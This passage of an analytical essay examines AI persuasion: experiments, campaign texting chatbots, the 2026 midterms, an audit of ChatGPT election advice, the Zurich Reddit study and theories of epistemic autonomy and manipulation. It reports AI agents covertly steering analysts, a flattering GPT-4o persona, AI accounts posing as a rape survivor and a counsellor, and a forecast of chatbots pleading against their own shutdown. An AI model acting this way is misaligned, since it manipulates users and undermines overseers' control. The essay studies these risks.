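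Analysts and agents agreed 86 percent of the time, but would have agreed about half the time without any influence. When the agent opposed an analyst's initial preference, the analyst switched in 60 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent when the agent agreed. Although 52 percent of the analysts felt the final recommendation was more their own than the AI's, the agents had influenced these analysts about as much as they influenced the rest.

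Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and a choice between two reasonable statistical methods is easier to change than a political opinion. The agents also had less influence on the final decision. When the agent recommended expanding the programme, 54 percent of analysts favoured expansion, compared with 36 percent when it advised against it. Still, these analysts couldn't avoid the subject the way people chatting about dinner and holidays can avoid economic policy.

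### From 100,000 texts to a few dozen voters

Political campaigns have to interrupt people to reach them. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried software that phoned almost 1,000 voters in five minutes. Nearly all hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer, according to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*.

Texting works a little better. In the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, 1.7 percent of the people texted had a conversation with the AI agent. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News that 10 to 20 percent of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. That range describes his firm's experience, although Tadepalli presents both figures as results from one campaign.

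Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people. At these rates, 1,700 reply, and 170 to 340 of them stay for an hour. If the conversation moves that group by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation did in the eight-week experiment, the campaign gains between 36 and 71 supporters.

This calculation assumes that Santalucia's figure holds for a campaign like Parsi's, and that the voters who stay are as easy to persuade as people in an experiment. It also assumes that the campaign's agent argues as well as the researchers' chatbot did, and that nobody who leaves within the hour changes their mind. The last assumption is surely too strict, because conversations in the experiments typically took less than ten minutes.

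Santalucia gave higher figures in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), where he said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. The number of new supporters varies enormously with these choices:

| Who the conversation affects | People affected, per 100,000 texted | New supporters, at 21 points |
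|---|---|---|
| 1.7% reply, and only those who stay an hour count | 170–340 | 36–71 |
| 1.7% reply, and all of them count | 1,700 | 357 |
| 5–10% reply, and only those who exchange ten texts count | 500–2,000 | 105–420 |
| 5–10% reply, and all of them count | 5,000–10,000 | 1,050–2,100 |

Vector's own totals point towards the lower reply rate. The firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. The figures could still be consistent if Vector texted each person several times. At five texts each, it would have reached 600,000 people, and about 6 percent of them would have replied.

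Even in the most generous row of the table, a campaign gains only about two new supporters for every hundred people it texts, and most of the effect would fade. If the same share remained after a month as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the 36 to 71 supporters would shrink to between 13 and 30.

AI can still be good value. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. For the same money, a campaign using chatbots could therefore persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many, although most of its spending would still go on people who never listen.

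The comparison with the secret chatbot is more worrying. A 21-point effect on 1.7 percent of people averages 0.36 points across everyone texted. The secret chatbot moved its users by an average of 1 point, including those who never raised the topic. A weak influence through a product that people use every day could therefore move more people than a strong one through texts they ignore. But the persuader would have to control that product, which a campaign that buys a texting service doesn't.

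### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, its effects should have been visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project estimates that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts (NHPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful Republican persuasion should have caused polls to overestimate them.

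Election results can't isolate the effect of the adverts, because Republicans could have lost badly for unrelated reasons. If the adverts won them one point while something else lost them five, the polls would have missed by the same four points. A polling error can also reflect only what happened in the last few days, because late polls would already have picked up anyone an advert had persuaded in September.

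An AI-made advert is also a poor test of what a chatbot can do, because it doesn't answer viewers' objections. In one, AI drew the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians in bronze armour, hiding in a Trojan horse. AI's main contribution may have been to cut costs. A campaign ad maker quoted in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms as Fake 'Death to America'* (2026) said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. This helps explain why spending on such adverts rose from less than $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle.

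The claim that the adverts failed comes mostly from strategists. One, the Democrat Basil Smikle, told NHPR that they were often too absurd to work, and that true stories told by real people do better. He may be right, but nobody compared similar voters who had and hadn't seen the adverts. Changing votes may not have been the main purpose. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) reports that a New York University centre thinks such adverts are probably better at raising money and mobilising supporters.

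Chatbot texts would be much easier to test. A campaign could wait until people reply, then randomly give half of them a persuasive agent and the other half a neutral one. If the true effect were 21 points, about 90 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. If the campaign instead randomised its whole texting list, it would need about 300,000 people in each group, because nearly everyone would ignore the text. No campaign seems to have published either test.

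### Voters who ask a chatbot themselves

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The campaign texts support his claim about attention. The evidence on changing existing views is mixed. Americans barely changed their views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, but people who initially disagreed on lesser-known issues changed theirs a lot.

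A chatbot that people choose to consult already has their attention, unlike a stranger who texts them. In a survey of American voters described in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary, but only 1 percent called AI their most credible source. Political groups have noticed this use of AI, and the left-wing organisation Run for Something now offers a service that tracks language models' output about candidates and suggests ways to change it.

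So far, the most popular chatbot seems to have used this position cautiously. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes an audit in which Princeton researchers sent political questions through the ChatGPT accounts of real voters in five states with close Senate races. In some questions, they gave a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom to vote for. Before the election, ChatGPT named one candidate as the better match in 2 of 576 answers. About a week after the election, when the researchers asked whom the person should have voted for, it named one in 34 of 616 answers, mostly Democrats.

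The new wording may partly explain the change, since advice about a finished election can't affect anyone's vote. But ChatGPT's sources changed too. Before the election, 78 percent of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product, and afterwards none did. ChatGPT's restraint therefore seems to have depended at least partly on arrangements that OpenAI made for the election and could change.

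The researchers also asked each question with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and off. After the election, answers that drew on memory leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.08 standard deviations, but this lean could have been due to chance. If it is real, it looks more like flattery than political persuasion.

### Operations that try to hide

Governments that run secret propaganda have fewer scruples than American campaigns, but Tadepalli finds little sign that AI has made their propaganda effective. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Its first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. A score of 1 means the operation stayed within one community on one platform, and a 6 means it provoked a policy response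 or a call for violence. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This is good evidence that AI doesn't make a clumsy operation succeed. It is weaker evidence about skilled ones, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and an operator who runs a downloaded model doesn't appear in its records. The five operations also used models that are now more than two years old. The scale measures reach, so an operation that changed the minds of a few hundred officials in private conversations would score low.

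Tadepalli also argues from experience, citing hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that anyone ever changed their mind after reading a post from one of them. He is probably right about most such posts, since few people pay attention to an unknown account. But people often don't know what changed their minds. In Anthropic's study, 77 percent of the analysts used their agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes word for word, while only 15 percent openly acknowledged borrowing them.

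Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. His evidence supports the narrower claim that AI hasn't yet visibly affected politics when it has to win strangers' attention. He deliberately leaves out other kinds of influence, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends. The people who came to believe that their chatbots were conscious changed their minds outside any experiment, but they were already using the chatbots, so nobody had to win their attention.

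### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure how well AI could persuade people who hadn't agreed to take part in a study. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months from late 2024, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. One account claimed to be a rape survivor, and another a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the original poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

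The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft had reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because people on this forum ask for counterarguments and read them, so the AI didn't have to win their attention. The human average also includes many hasty comments, and a delta doesn't show whether someone still held the new view a month later.

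The invented identities make the figure still harder to interpret. A reader persuaded by a supposed trauma counsellor may be deferring to her claimed experience more than to her argument. A campaign chatbot openly identified as AI might not get the same deference. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used it to examine how the AI presented its identities, signalled authority and aligned itself with the people it was addressing.

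The researchers defended the deception by arguing that people would have behaved differently if they had known they were talking to AI. They also said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. But the forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, and people there had discussed personal matters with someone who didn't exist. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla show that researchers can study secret persuasion with less deception. Their participants had at least joined a study and knew they were using a chatbot, though not what it was trying to do.

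### Why campaigns might hide the chatbot

Voters may punish a campaign for using AI at all. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) tests whether people in the United States and Britain penalize campaigns for trying to persuade voters and, separately, for using AI to do it. Participants named a political issue, then imagined that a campaign with a different position had contacted them about it through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The persuasive versions described how the campaigner or chatbot would adapt its arguments to their replies.

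This design separates dislike of AI from dislike of being targeted for persuasion, which are easy to confuse. But participants only imagined the conversation, which is different from having one. In the conspiracy study, forewarning people made little difference to how far they changed their minds. Disclosure might therefore lead many people to refuse a conversation while doing little to reduce its effect on those who accept.

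Other surveys suggest the dislike is widespread. UA.News cites one in which 73 percent of respondents considered AI-made images or video in political advertising unacceptable. After a Republican video showed the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico making comments he never made, he tried to benefit from this dislike by ending his own adverts with the line "Made by humans, not A.I."

A penalty of this kind gives campaigns a reason to hide their use of AI. According to DT Next, three companies told reporters in 2024 that campaigns would buy their AI tools only if the public never found out. Only 27 percent of the AI-made adverts that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified by 11 October 2026 carried a label. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI. Parsi's campaign told them anyway, and he personally phoned every voter who objected to the chatbot.

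## When does influence violate epistemic autonomy?

A voter who learns that a friendly campaign volunteer was a chatbot may feel wronged, even if everything it wrote was true. The wrong is hard to identify because people take most of their beliefs from others and usually don't mind. Hardly anyone has personally checked that smoking causes cancer, for example. If epistemic autonomy required people to form their beliefs without relying on others, no one would have it.

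### Trusting others for good reasons

In *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), Elizabeth Fricker allows people to rely on a speaker who is sincere and better placed to know than they are, provided they recognise this and know of no serious testimony to the contrary. For example, a woman may rely on an accountant to judge her bank if she knows his record and has heard no other accountant disagree. Philosophers sometimes describe the autonomous thinker more strictly, as someone who takes nobody's word for anything. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a book on epistemic autonomy quotes Fricker's verdict that any human who tried to live this way would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent".

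Linda Zagzebski (2014) goes further, arguing in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that governing one's own mind well can require believing on authority. In her view, someone who conscientiously judges that another person is more likely to get the truth should let that person's belief replace their own reasons rather than add it to them.

Suppose a doctor answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a patient answers 60 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 42 questions in a hundred, and the doctor is right on 36 of those. If the patient always defers to the doctor, she is right 90 percent of the time. If she instead keeps her own answer in a random third of the disagreements, she gains 2 correct answers and loses 12, so her score falls to 80 percent.

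Such complete deference is risky if the authority becomes unreliable. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticises the idea that people should replace all their earlier reasons. A member of the imaginary banking movement who had done this would have little left to help her notice that its chatbot was wrong. Zagzebski can reply that the member still judges for herself whom to trust, and that her trust should weaken if she often finds the authority's teachings mistaken.

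But Zagzebski's final test of a belief is whether it survives the person's own conscientious reflection, now and in the future. Baril objects in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book, that a harmonious mind isn't always rational. In *A Streetcar Named Desire*, Stella refuses to believe her sister, who says Stella's husband raped her. This refusal may give Stella peace of mind, but it doesn't make her more rational. A doctrine with an answer to every doubt could make its followers' minds very harmonious. Zagzebski also requires a community to listen to outside critics and to its own dissenting members, but the banking movement's program collects doubts only to find out which reply keeps people paying.

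In their October 2026 book *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy argued that any autonomy worth having depends on other people, tools and technology. If they are right, relying on a chatbot doesn't in itself violate autonomy, but some kinds of reliance might. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, a page about the research project behind the book, notes that deferring about values seems more troubling than deferring about facts. People can reasonably take an expert's word that a vaccine is safe, but it would be stranger to take an expert's word that the community matters more than the individual. Followers of an ideology are expected to accept both kinds of claim, often from the same source.

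### Beliefs that someone else installed

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly gives Mr Truetemp an implant that measures the temperature and makes him believe the reading. He correctly believes that it is 104 degrees. Most philosophers agree that he doesn't know this, but disagree about why. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter imagines better implants, which also make Truetemp believe that he has good reasons and base his belief on them. He still doesn't seem to know the temperature. Carter concludes that knowledge requires a belief to be autonomous as well as justified, a view he develops in his book *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022).

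Alfred Mele's cases of psychological twins suggest that we can't tell whether a belief is autonomous from the believer's present state of mind alone. In Carter's version, Ann has read in a book that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Scientists brainwash Beth until her beliefs about Roman history exactly match Ann's, but only Ann's belief about Tiro seems to be her own. By the same reasoning, an interview with a contented member of a movement can't settle whether the movement violated her autonomy, because the answer depends partly on how she came to be contented.

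John Christman asks how people would react if they learned where an attitude came from. He describes a woman who has rejected many habits that she traces to a childhood abuser. She doesn't remember that the abuser also taught her to play the piano, which she loves. Christman thinks her piano playing isn't autonomous if she would feel alienated from it on learning this.

Carter applies this idea to knowledge and finds that it goes wrong in both directions. Suppose Truetemp hates meteorologists because one treated him badly when he was a child. He might feel alienated from a good belief about yesterday's weather on learning that it came from a meteorologist. If he were instead an enthusiast for merging humans with machines, he would be delighted to discover the implant, but his delight wouldn't turn its readings into knowledge. Christman was writing about autonomy in general, not knowledge,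 so these cases don't refute his original view. They do show that people's approval of a process is an unreliable guide to whether it respects their reasoning.

On Carter's own test, a belief lacks autonomy if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed their cognitive competences, or before they had any, and as a result can't easily give it up. If Truetemp could drop the belief but checks the implant, finds it reliable and decides to keep the belief, he may well know the temperature. Exercising competence also takes more than using one's mind at some point. The surgeons still bypass Truetemp's competence if they let him choose his future beliefs while he is drunk, or in a room where he has no information and can only flip a coin. A lonely man who agrees to a doctrine at four in the morning, after hours of talking to a chatbot, might be in a similar position.

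However, some influence bypasses people's reasoning only partly. Schwengerer, in *Partially Autonomous Belief*, argues that Carter's test handles such cases badly. One example is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement, which can affect whether they believe it. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, describe research showing that repetition has a similar effect, making statements more believable whether or not they are true. Someone who hears the same slogan every day can still reason about it, but not quite as well as before. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a set of features that come in degrees, which seems to suit slogans and chatbots better than a single threshold.

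### What makes influence manipulative

Carter's test is about the person who ends up with the belief. Theories of manipulation are mostly about what the influencer does.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Secrecy matters on this account because people can't allow for an influence they don't know about. A teacher who quietly steers her pupils towards discovering a proof for themselves isn't manipulating them, because she exploits no weakness. But the definition has trouble with open guilt trips, such as when a man announces that he will sulk until his wife gives in, and then does. Defenders can reply that she sees the sulking but not how it works on her. If that counts as hidden, though, so does much honest influence, because few people understand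 why a good argument moves them.

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) identifies manipulation by the manipulator's aim, which is to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fit their situation badly. A recruiter who thinks the banks are sound but terrifies a pensioner about them is manipulating her, openly or not. On this account, true statements can also be used to manipulate. Klincewicz and colleagues mention news coverage that calls a white citizen's offence "crime" and an immigrant's offence "immigrant crime". Each report may be accurate, but an editor could use the label to make readers more afraid of immigrants than the facts justify.

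Pressure is harder for Noggle to explain, because someone who takes into account that a refusal really will hurt a friend isn't making a mistake. Noggle later argued that pressure also works through a kind of mistake, because it tempts people to act against their own better judgement. A more serious problem in applying Noggle's original account to engineered ideologies is that it depends on what the influencer thinks is appropriate. On that account, a sincere believer who terrifies the same pensioner isn't manipulating her, since he thinks she should be terrified. And a program that keeps the most frightening message because it recruits the most people has no view about how much fear is appropriate.

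Michael Klenk's account fits that program better. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), he argues that manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows people the reasons that apply to them. This describes whoever deploys a chatbot that picks its replies only by how far they are likely to shift opinions. The best counterexample is a cynical salesman who would say anything but finds that the complete truth sells best this week. His customer gets everything she needs to decide well, so it seems odd to say that he has manipulated her. But next week a lie may sell better, and he will tell it. Carelessness may therefore do a great deal of harm over a million conversations even if it does none in a particular one. This makes Klenk's account more useful for judging a system than for judging what happened to a particular listener.

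### Bubbles and echo chambers

What a person can reason about also depends on the people around them. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear relevant outside voices, perhaps only because all their friends read the same things. In an echo chamber, people may hear outsiders often but have learned to distrust them.

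The remedies differ. A member of the banking movement who has only ever read its newsletter is in a bubble, and a good newspaper article might burst it. Suppose instead that the chatbot has told her that journalists work for the banks and will soon attack the movement. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the chatbot is honest, and that an attack is three times as likely if it is honest as if it isn't. When a critical article appears, her odds rise from 3 to 2 to 9 to 2, so she is now 82 percent sure that the chatbot is honest. She has calculated correctly from a wrong assumption. Newspapers would probably criticise a group that takes a tenth of its members' income whether or not its chatbot was honest, so the article shouldn't have changed her confidence in the chatbot.

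Nguyen thinks that people in an echo chamber may be reasoning quite well from misplaced trust, and that more facts won't help until someone repairs that trust. One of his examples is Derek Black, who grew up as the expected heir of the American white nationalist movement. At college, a Jewish fellow student invited Black to Sabbath dinners. Black kept going, came to trust people there, and eventually renounced the movement.

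### Four questions

These theories disagree about definitions, but together they suggest four questions to ask about any attempt to influence someone:

1. Could the person inspect the reasons?
2. Would they endorse the process if they saw it?
3. Can they still respond to counter-evidence?
4. Can they leave?

Fricker requires listeners to have grounds for trusting a speaker, and Susser and colleagues object to hidden influence. On both views, it matters that people can inspect the reasons. Those reasons needn't be about the subject itself. Matheson and Lougheed report that T. M. Scanlon allows autonomous people to rely on someone else's judgement if they can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct.

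The question about endorsement comes from Christman. Klenk's account suggests that when people see the process, they should check whether anyone cared about giving them reasons.

Responding to counter-evidence is close to the second half of Carter's test, since people can't easily give up a belief that no evidence could shift. It is also central to Tanesini's view of intellectual autonomy as the responsible use of an ability to form, revise and sustain beliefs in light of one's own reasons. Echo chambers damage this ability by corrupting people's sources of evidence.

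The question about leaving is partly practical, because people can't easily test a belief if they would lose their friends, their home or their only companion by doing so. Benjamin Zablocki made a similar point about groups that gradually increase how much members would lose by leaving.

| Influence | Could they inspect the reasons? | Would they endorse the process? | Can they respond to counter-evidence? | Can they leave? |
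|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument full of true facts | Mostly | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The same argument with false facts | Only if they check | No | Yes, if a correction reaches them | Yes |
| Covert steering by a trusted assistant | The arguments, but not the aim | Probably not | Yes, but the assistant may filter it | Yes, but they see no reason to |
| Flattering persona | There are few to inspect | Often | Less over time | At a growing cost |

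**An open argument full of true facts** comes closest to persuasion and is at most a mild violation of epistemic autonomy. The main problem is that AI can make claims faster than a listener can check them. In the debater experiments, AI typically made about 37 claims, which would take more than an hour to check at two minutes each. Anyone impressed by the length of the list rather than its contents is being swayed by something other than reasons. But a long book could have the same effect, and the listener can go back to the claims later, ask someone else about them or ignore them.

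**False facts** may not change how a conversation feels. The listener still weighs the claims, asks questions and changes her mind, so Carter's test wouldn't count her new belief as installed. The test concerns what knowledge requires besides truth, and it isn't designed to detect lies. The endorsement question does detect them, because hardly anyone would approve of a process that gives them invented evidence. It also matters whether the falsehood was an honest mistake. A speaker who carelessly repeats a wrong figure misleads people, but one who invents a figure, or who rewards software for whatever convinces people, is using their reasoning against them. Correcting a falsehood promptly can often undo the damage, as it did in the conspiracy experiments.

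**Covert steering** doesn't require lies. In Anthropic's study of analysts, the agents argued honestly for whichever method a secret coin toss had picked. The analysts could inspect every argument, and neither choice was a mistake, so on Noggle's account it isn't obvious that anyone manipulated them. Yet they would have listened differently if they had known about the coin toss. They were wrong about how impartial their adviser was, which matters given Fricker's requirement of sincerity. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that trust in AI sources should rest on properties people can verify, such as competence and openness to disproof. Users can check whether an assistant's answers are correct, but they can't easily check why it mentioned one good option and not another.

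The problem grows if the same assistant also supplies the counter-evidence. *Epistemological Fault Lines* points out that a search engine returns several documents for people to compare, while a chatbot combines them into one answer and makes checking optional. Users are free to leave, but influence they don't notice gives them no reason to.

**A flattering persona** is in some ways the most open of the four, because users can see the compliments. Many would also endorse the process, as some of GPT-4o's defenders seem to have. Carter's machine enthusiast shows why endorsement isn't enough. Flattery gives people confidence without reasons, and if the persona also teaches its user that critics are jealous or frightened, the two of them form an echo chamber that the user can't leave without losing a friend, perhaps their only one.

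Choosing such a companion knowingly does affect who is responsible. Carter compares a driver drugged by someone else with one who took the drug on purpose. Both are equally unable to drive safely, but only the second is to blame for crashing. Similarly, a user who deliberately chose a flattering companion might share the blame for the beliefs he formed, but he would be no better able than an unwitting user to know whether they were true.

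The question about counter-evidence seems the most important of the four, because people who can still respond to evidence have a chance of discovering a false fact or a hidden aim, and of realizing that they should leave. Without that ability, they may stay wrong even after someone points out all the other problems.

### Doesn't every childhood fail?

Parents teach small children about God, manners and their country before the children can weigh any of it. Carter's test explicitly covers beliefs that people acquire before they have any competence that could be bypassed. Many religious communities also discourage doubt and make leaving painful. If all of this violates epistemic autonomy under the four questions, the questions seem to rule out ordinary parts of life.

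The best reply is that a child whose parents taught her nothing would have no beliefs with which to judge anything else. It makes more sense to ask, when she is older, whether she can examine what she learned, hear people who disagree, and change her mind without losing everything. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg similarly argued that adults owe children an upbringing that keeps important choices open until the children can make them. He discussed a case in which the US Supreme Court had let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade.

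Most children also hear from teachers, friends and relatives who contradict one another, and no parent tests many versions of a doctrine to see which one best prevents doubt. An engineered system could give millions of people the same influence and correct its own failures within days. This difference is real, but it is one of degree, since some families control nearly everything their children hear. A woman who leaves a strict religious community may also lose her parents and all her friends, whereas a chatbot user may only have to cancel a subscription. It would be more consistent to accept that some upbringings violate autonomy than to exempt them because they are traditional, though that wouldn't settle whether anyone should intervene.

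The reply falls short on the question about endorsement. A woman who grew up happily in a faith will probably approve of how her parents raised her, but they helped form the standards she judges by. The same is true of someone who has spent ten years in the banking movement. Zagzebski could fairly answer that nobody can judge their beliefs from outside their own mind, and that everyone has to begin by trusting it. But then we can't use approval to tell a good upbringing from a successful indoctrination. The only difference left is whether outside evidence and criticism can still affect what the person believes, and for a faith that makes few testable claims, it may be hard to say what would count as evidence.

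### Protection can become control

People who try to protect others' autonomy may end up overriding it. The American deprogrammers who kidnapped adult converts believed they were setting them free. Philosophers call a milder form of this "epistemic paternalism", which means controlling what evidence people see so that they are more likely to reach the truth. In Alvin Goldman's favourite example, judges keep some evidence from jurors because it would probably mislead them. Goldman thinks the practice is often justified, since nobody can assess all the evidence on everything.

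A company that trains its chatbot to refuse to argue for conspiracy theories does something similar. It may well leave users with fewer false beliefs, but it also decides for them which arguments they will hear, and they might have learned something by working out what was wrong with a bad one.

The natural reply is to apply the four questions to the protector too. Kidnapping fails them, since the convert can't leave. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them passes easily, and so does offering them an opposing argument they are free to ignore. In a chapter that Matheson and Lougheed summarise, Robert Simpson argues that people who control information should also consult those they are trying to help, because they can't help others' inquiries well without knowing what those people want to find out.

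This reply is weakest for the people who most need protection. Gentle methods may no longer work on someone in an echo chamber, who may take a warning as one more attack. Robin McKenna defends a compromise in the same book. He thinks that where a large minority rejects climate science, marketing techniques might work better than more evidence, and might even help people to reason about the subject. He may be right, but a movement could justify its own techniques in the same way, since its leaders also believe that they have the truth and that outsiders are too prejudiced to hear it.

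Stronger protection therefore requires someone to decide that another person can no longer respond to evidence, and whoever decides may be mistaken or have something to gain. When courts keep evidence from a jury, they limit this danger because the rules are public, both sides can argue about what to exclude, and a higher court can overrule the judge. A company that decides which arguments its chatbot will make to hundreds of millions of people may face none of these limits.

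## Could persuasive AI change who holds power?

A company that decides which arguments its chatbot will make has some power over everyone who uses it. Several writers go further and argue that persuasive AI could change which movements, governments or even machines control the future. They rely mostly on reasoning and history, and experiments have tested only parts of their case.

### Stronger ideologies without smarter machines

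Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that this could happen before any AI matched people's general intelligence. Much narrower tools might be enough, such as software that tests propaganda on different audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and coaches that tell a human persuader what to say next. The argument has four steps:

1. Persuasion tools improve faster than people's defences against them.
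2. Ideological groups adopt the tools, both to win converts and to strengthen the faith of existing members.
3. Some groups get better tools than others. Large groups pull further ahead, because they have more money and data with which to improve them.
4. The world ends up with fewer, more powerful ideologies, which split less often because the tools keep each doctrine uniform.

Kokotajlo expected the tools to pull ahead mainly because they depend on AI and large collections of data, both of which were advancing rapidly. Software also learns faster, because it can draw on feedback from millions of conversations, whereas a human propagandist has only a few unclear results to learn from. But Kokotajlo expected defences to improve too, and thought the overall shift would be gradual and fairly small. Kokotajlo gave only a 5 percent chance that the problem is more important than AI alignment,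 the task of making AI systems do what people intend.

A small shift could still decide whether a movement grows. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a tool that makes ideas spread 10 percent better. If such a tool raises the reproduction number, R, from 0.8 to 0.88, a hundred converts lead to about 730 recruits instead of 400 before the movement dies out. If R starts at 0.95, the same improvement takes it above 1, and the movement keeps growing.

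Political campaigns have already adopted persuasive AI tools, which is good evidence that other groups will too. Violent groups might also find models that will help them. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both sympathetic and coercive arguments when prompted to persuade a user to join ISIS. That evaluation tested whether models would try to persuade people, not whether they would succeed.

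The prediction of fewer ideologies is weaker. One reader replied that the number might stay the same while each ideology became harder to leave. People would then find it harder to debate or cooperate, and fewer sources would be trusted by all sides. Kokotajlo agreed and said that emphasising the number may have been a mistake. The reader's scenario also requires less to go wrong, because it could happen even if every group had equally good tools for keeping its members. But those tools would have to strengthen commitment, and the experiments with GPT-4 and with flattering chatbots give mixed evidence on whether they would.

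### What Barnes expected by now

Beth Barnes made more specific forecasts in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Barnes described three systems and estimated the chance that about $100 million of work could produce each one at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

| System | What it would do to about half the people who used it | Barnes's estimate | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
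| Highly persuasive stranger | They trust it above other sources for days, despite knowing that it may lie | 15% | Forewarned people still change their minds, but this doesn't show that they trust the AI above other sources |
| Companion | They grow attached over months, and it influences them as much as an opinionated partner would | 30% | Some people are strongly attached, but its influence on their other beliefs is unclear |
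| Assistant | They prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% | Many American voters get election information from AI, but only 1 percent call it their most credible source |

Barnes also sketched how the world might look after five and ten years. In the middle scenario for about 2026, assistants learn from users' ratings to tell people what they want to hear. This has largely come true, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. In the same scenario, Western governments require assistants to pass on official election information. ChatGPT did cite an official source before the 2026 midterms, but OpenAI had arranged this itself.

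Some developments came earlier than Barnes forecast, but in a different form. In Barnes's middle scenario, by about 2031, 1 percent of people give money to AI-promoted cults or regularly talk to an AI that promotes one. Spiralism appeared only four years after the forecast, but its estimated 10,000 cases equalled about 0.005 percent of ChatGPT's daily users. Barnes also expected skilled or wealthy people to start such cults on purpose, but nobody seems to have designed Spiralism.

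In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, companies fight regulation by having companion chatbots tell users that they are afraid of being shut down. A commenter on Barnes's essay suspected that chatbots would do this without any company's encouragement. The commenter asked GPT-3 five times about an imaginary bill to restrict chatbots, and it supported the bill twice, opposed it twice and gave a confused answer once. The commenter predicted that chatbots would plead more if people rewarded them for it. Events since then fit this prediction better than Barnes's scenario, because the people who campaigned for GPT-4o were opposing the company that made it.

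Barnes was right that data would be easy to get. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their persuasion model on 56,283 conversations, which would cost less than $200,000 at that rate. But Barnes doubted that short conversations could change political views much, and expected long relationships to matter more. Nine-minute chats have since proved quite effective, at least for a while. There is still little evidence about long relationships.

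### The case against fanaticism

Some people who study the long-term future worry more about who might benefit from persuasion than about persuasion itself. They call an ideology fanatical if its followers are absolutely certain of it, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. Martin Luther King Jr. had strong convictions but doesn't meet this definition, because he was open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

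Proponents of the argument draw their historical evidence from 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths. The ten worst account for 68 percent of the deaths. Proponents think fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo.

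The proponents decided for themselves which episodes were fanatical, and they excluded accidental famines and epidemics. They argue that technology will eventually prevent most accidental deaths, so the future will depend more on what powerful people want. That is a sensible reason to study intentional killing, but the exclusion also removes many deaths caused by indifference or greed, such as those in the famines of British India. Indifferent rulers could also do great harm with advanced AI.

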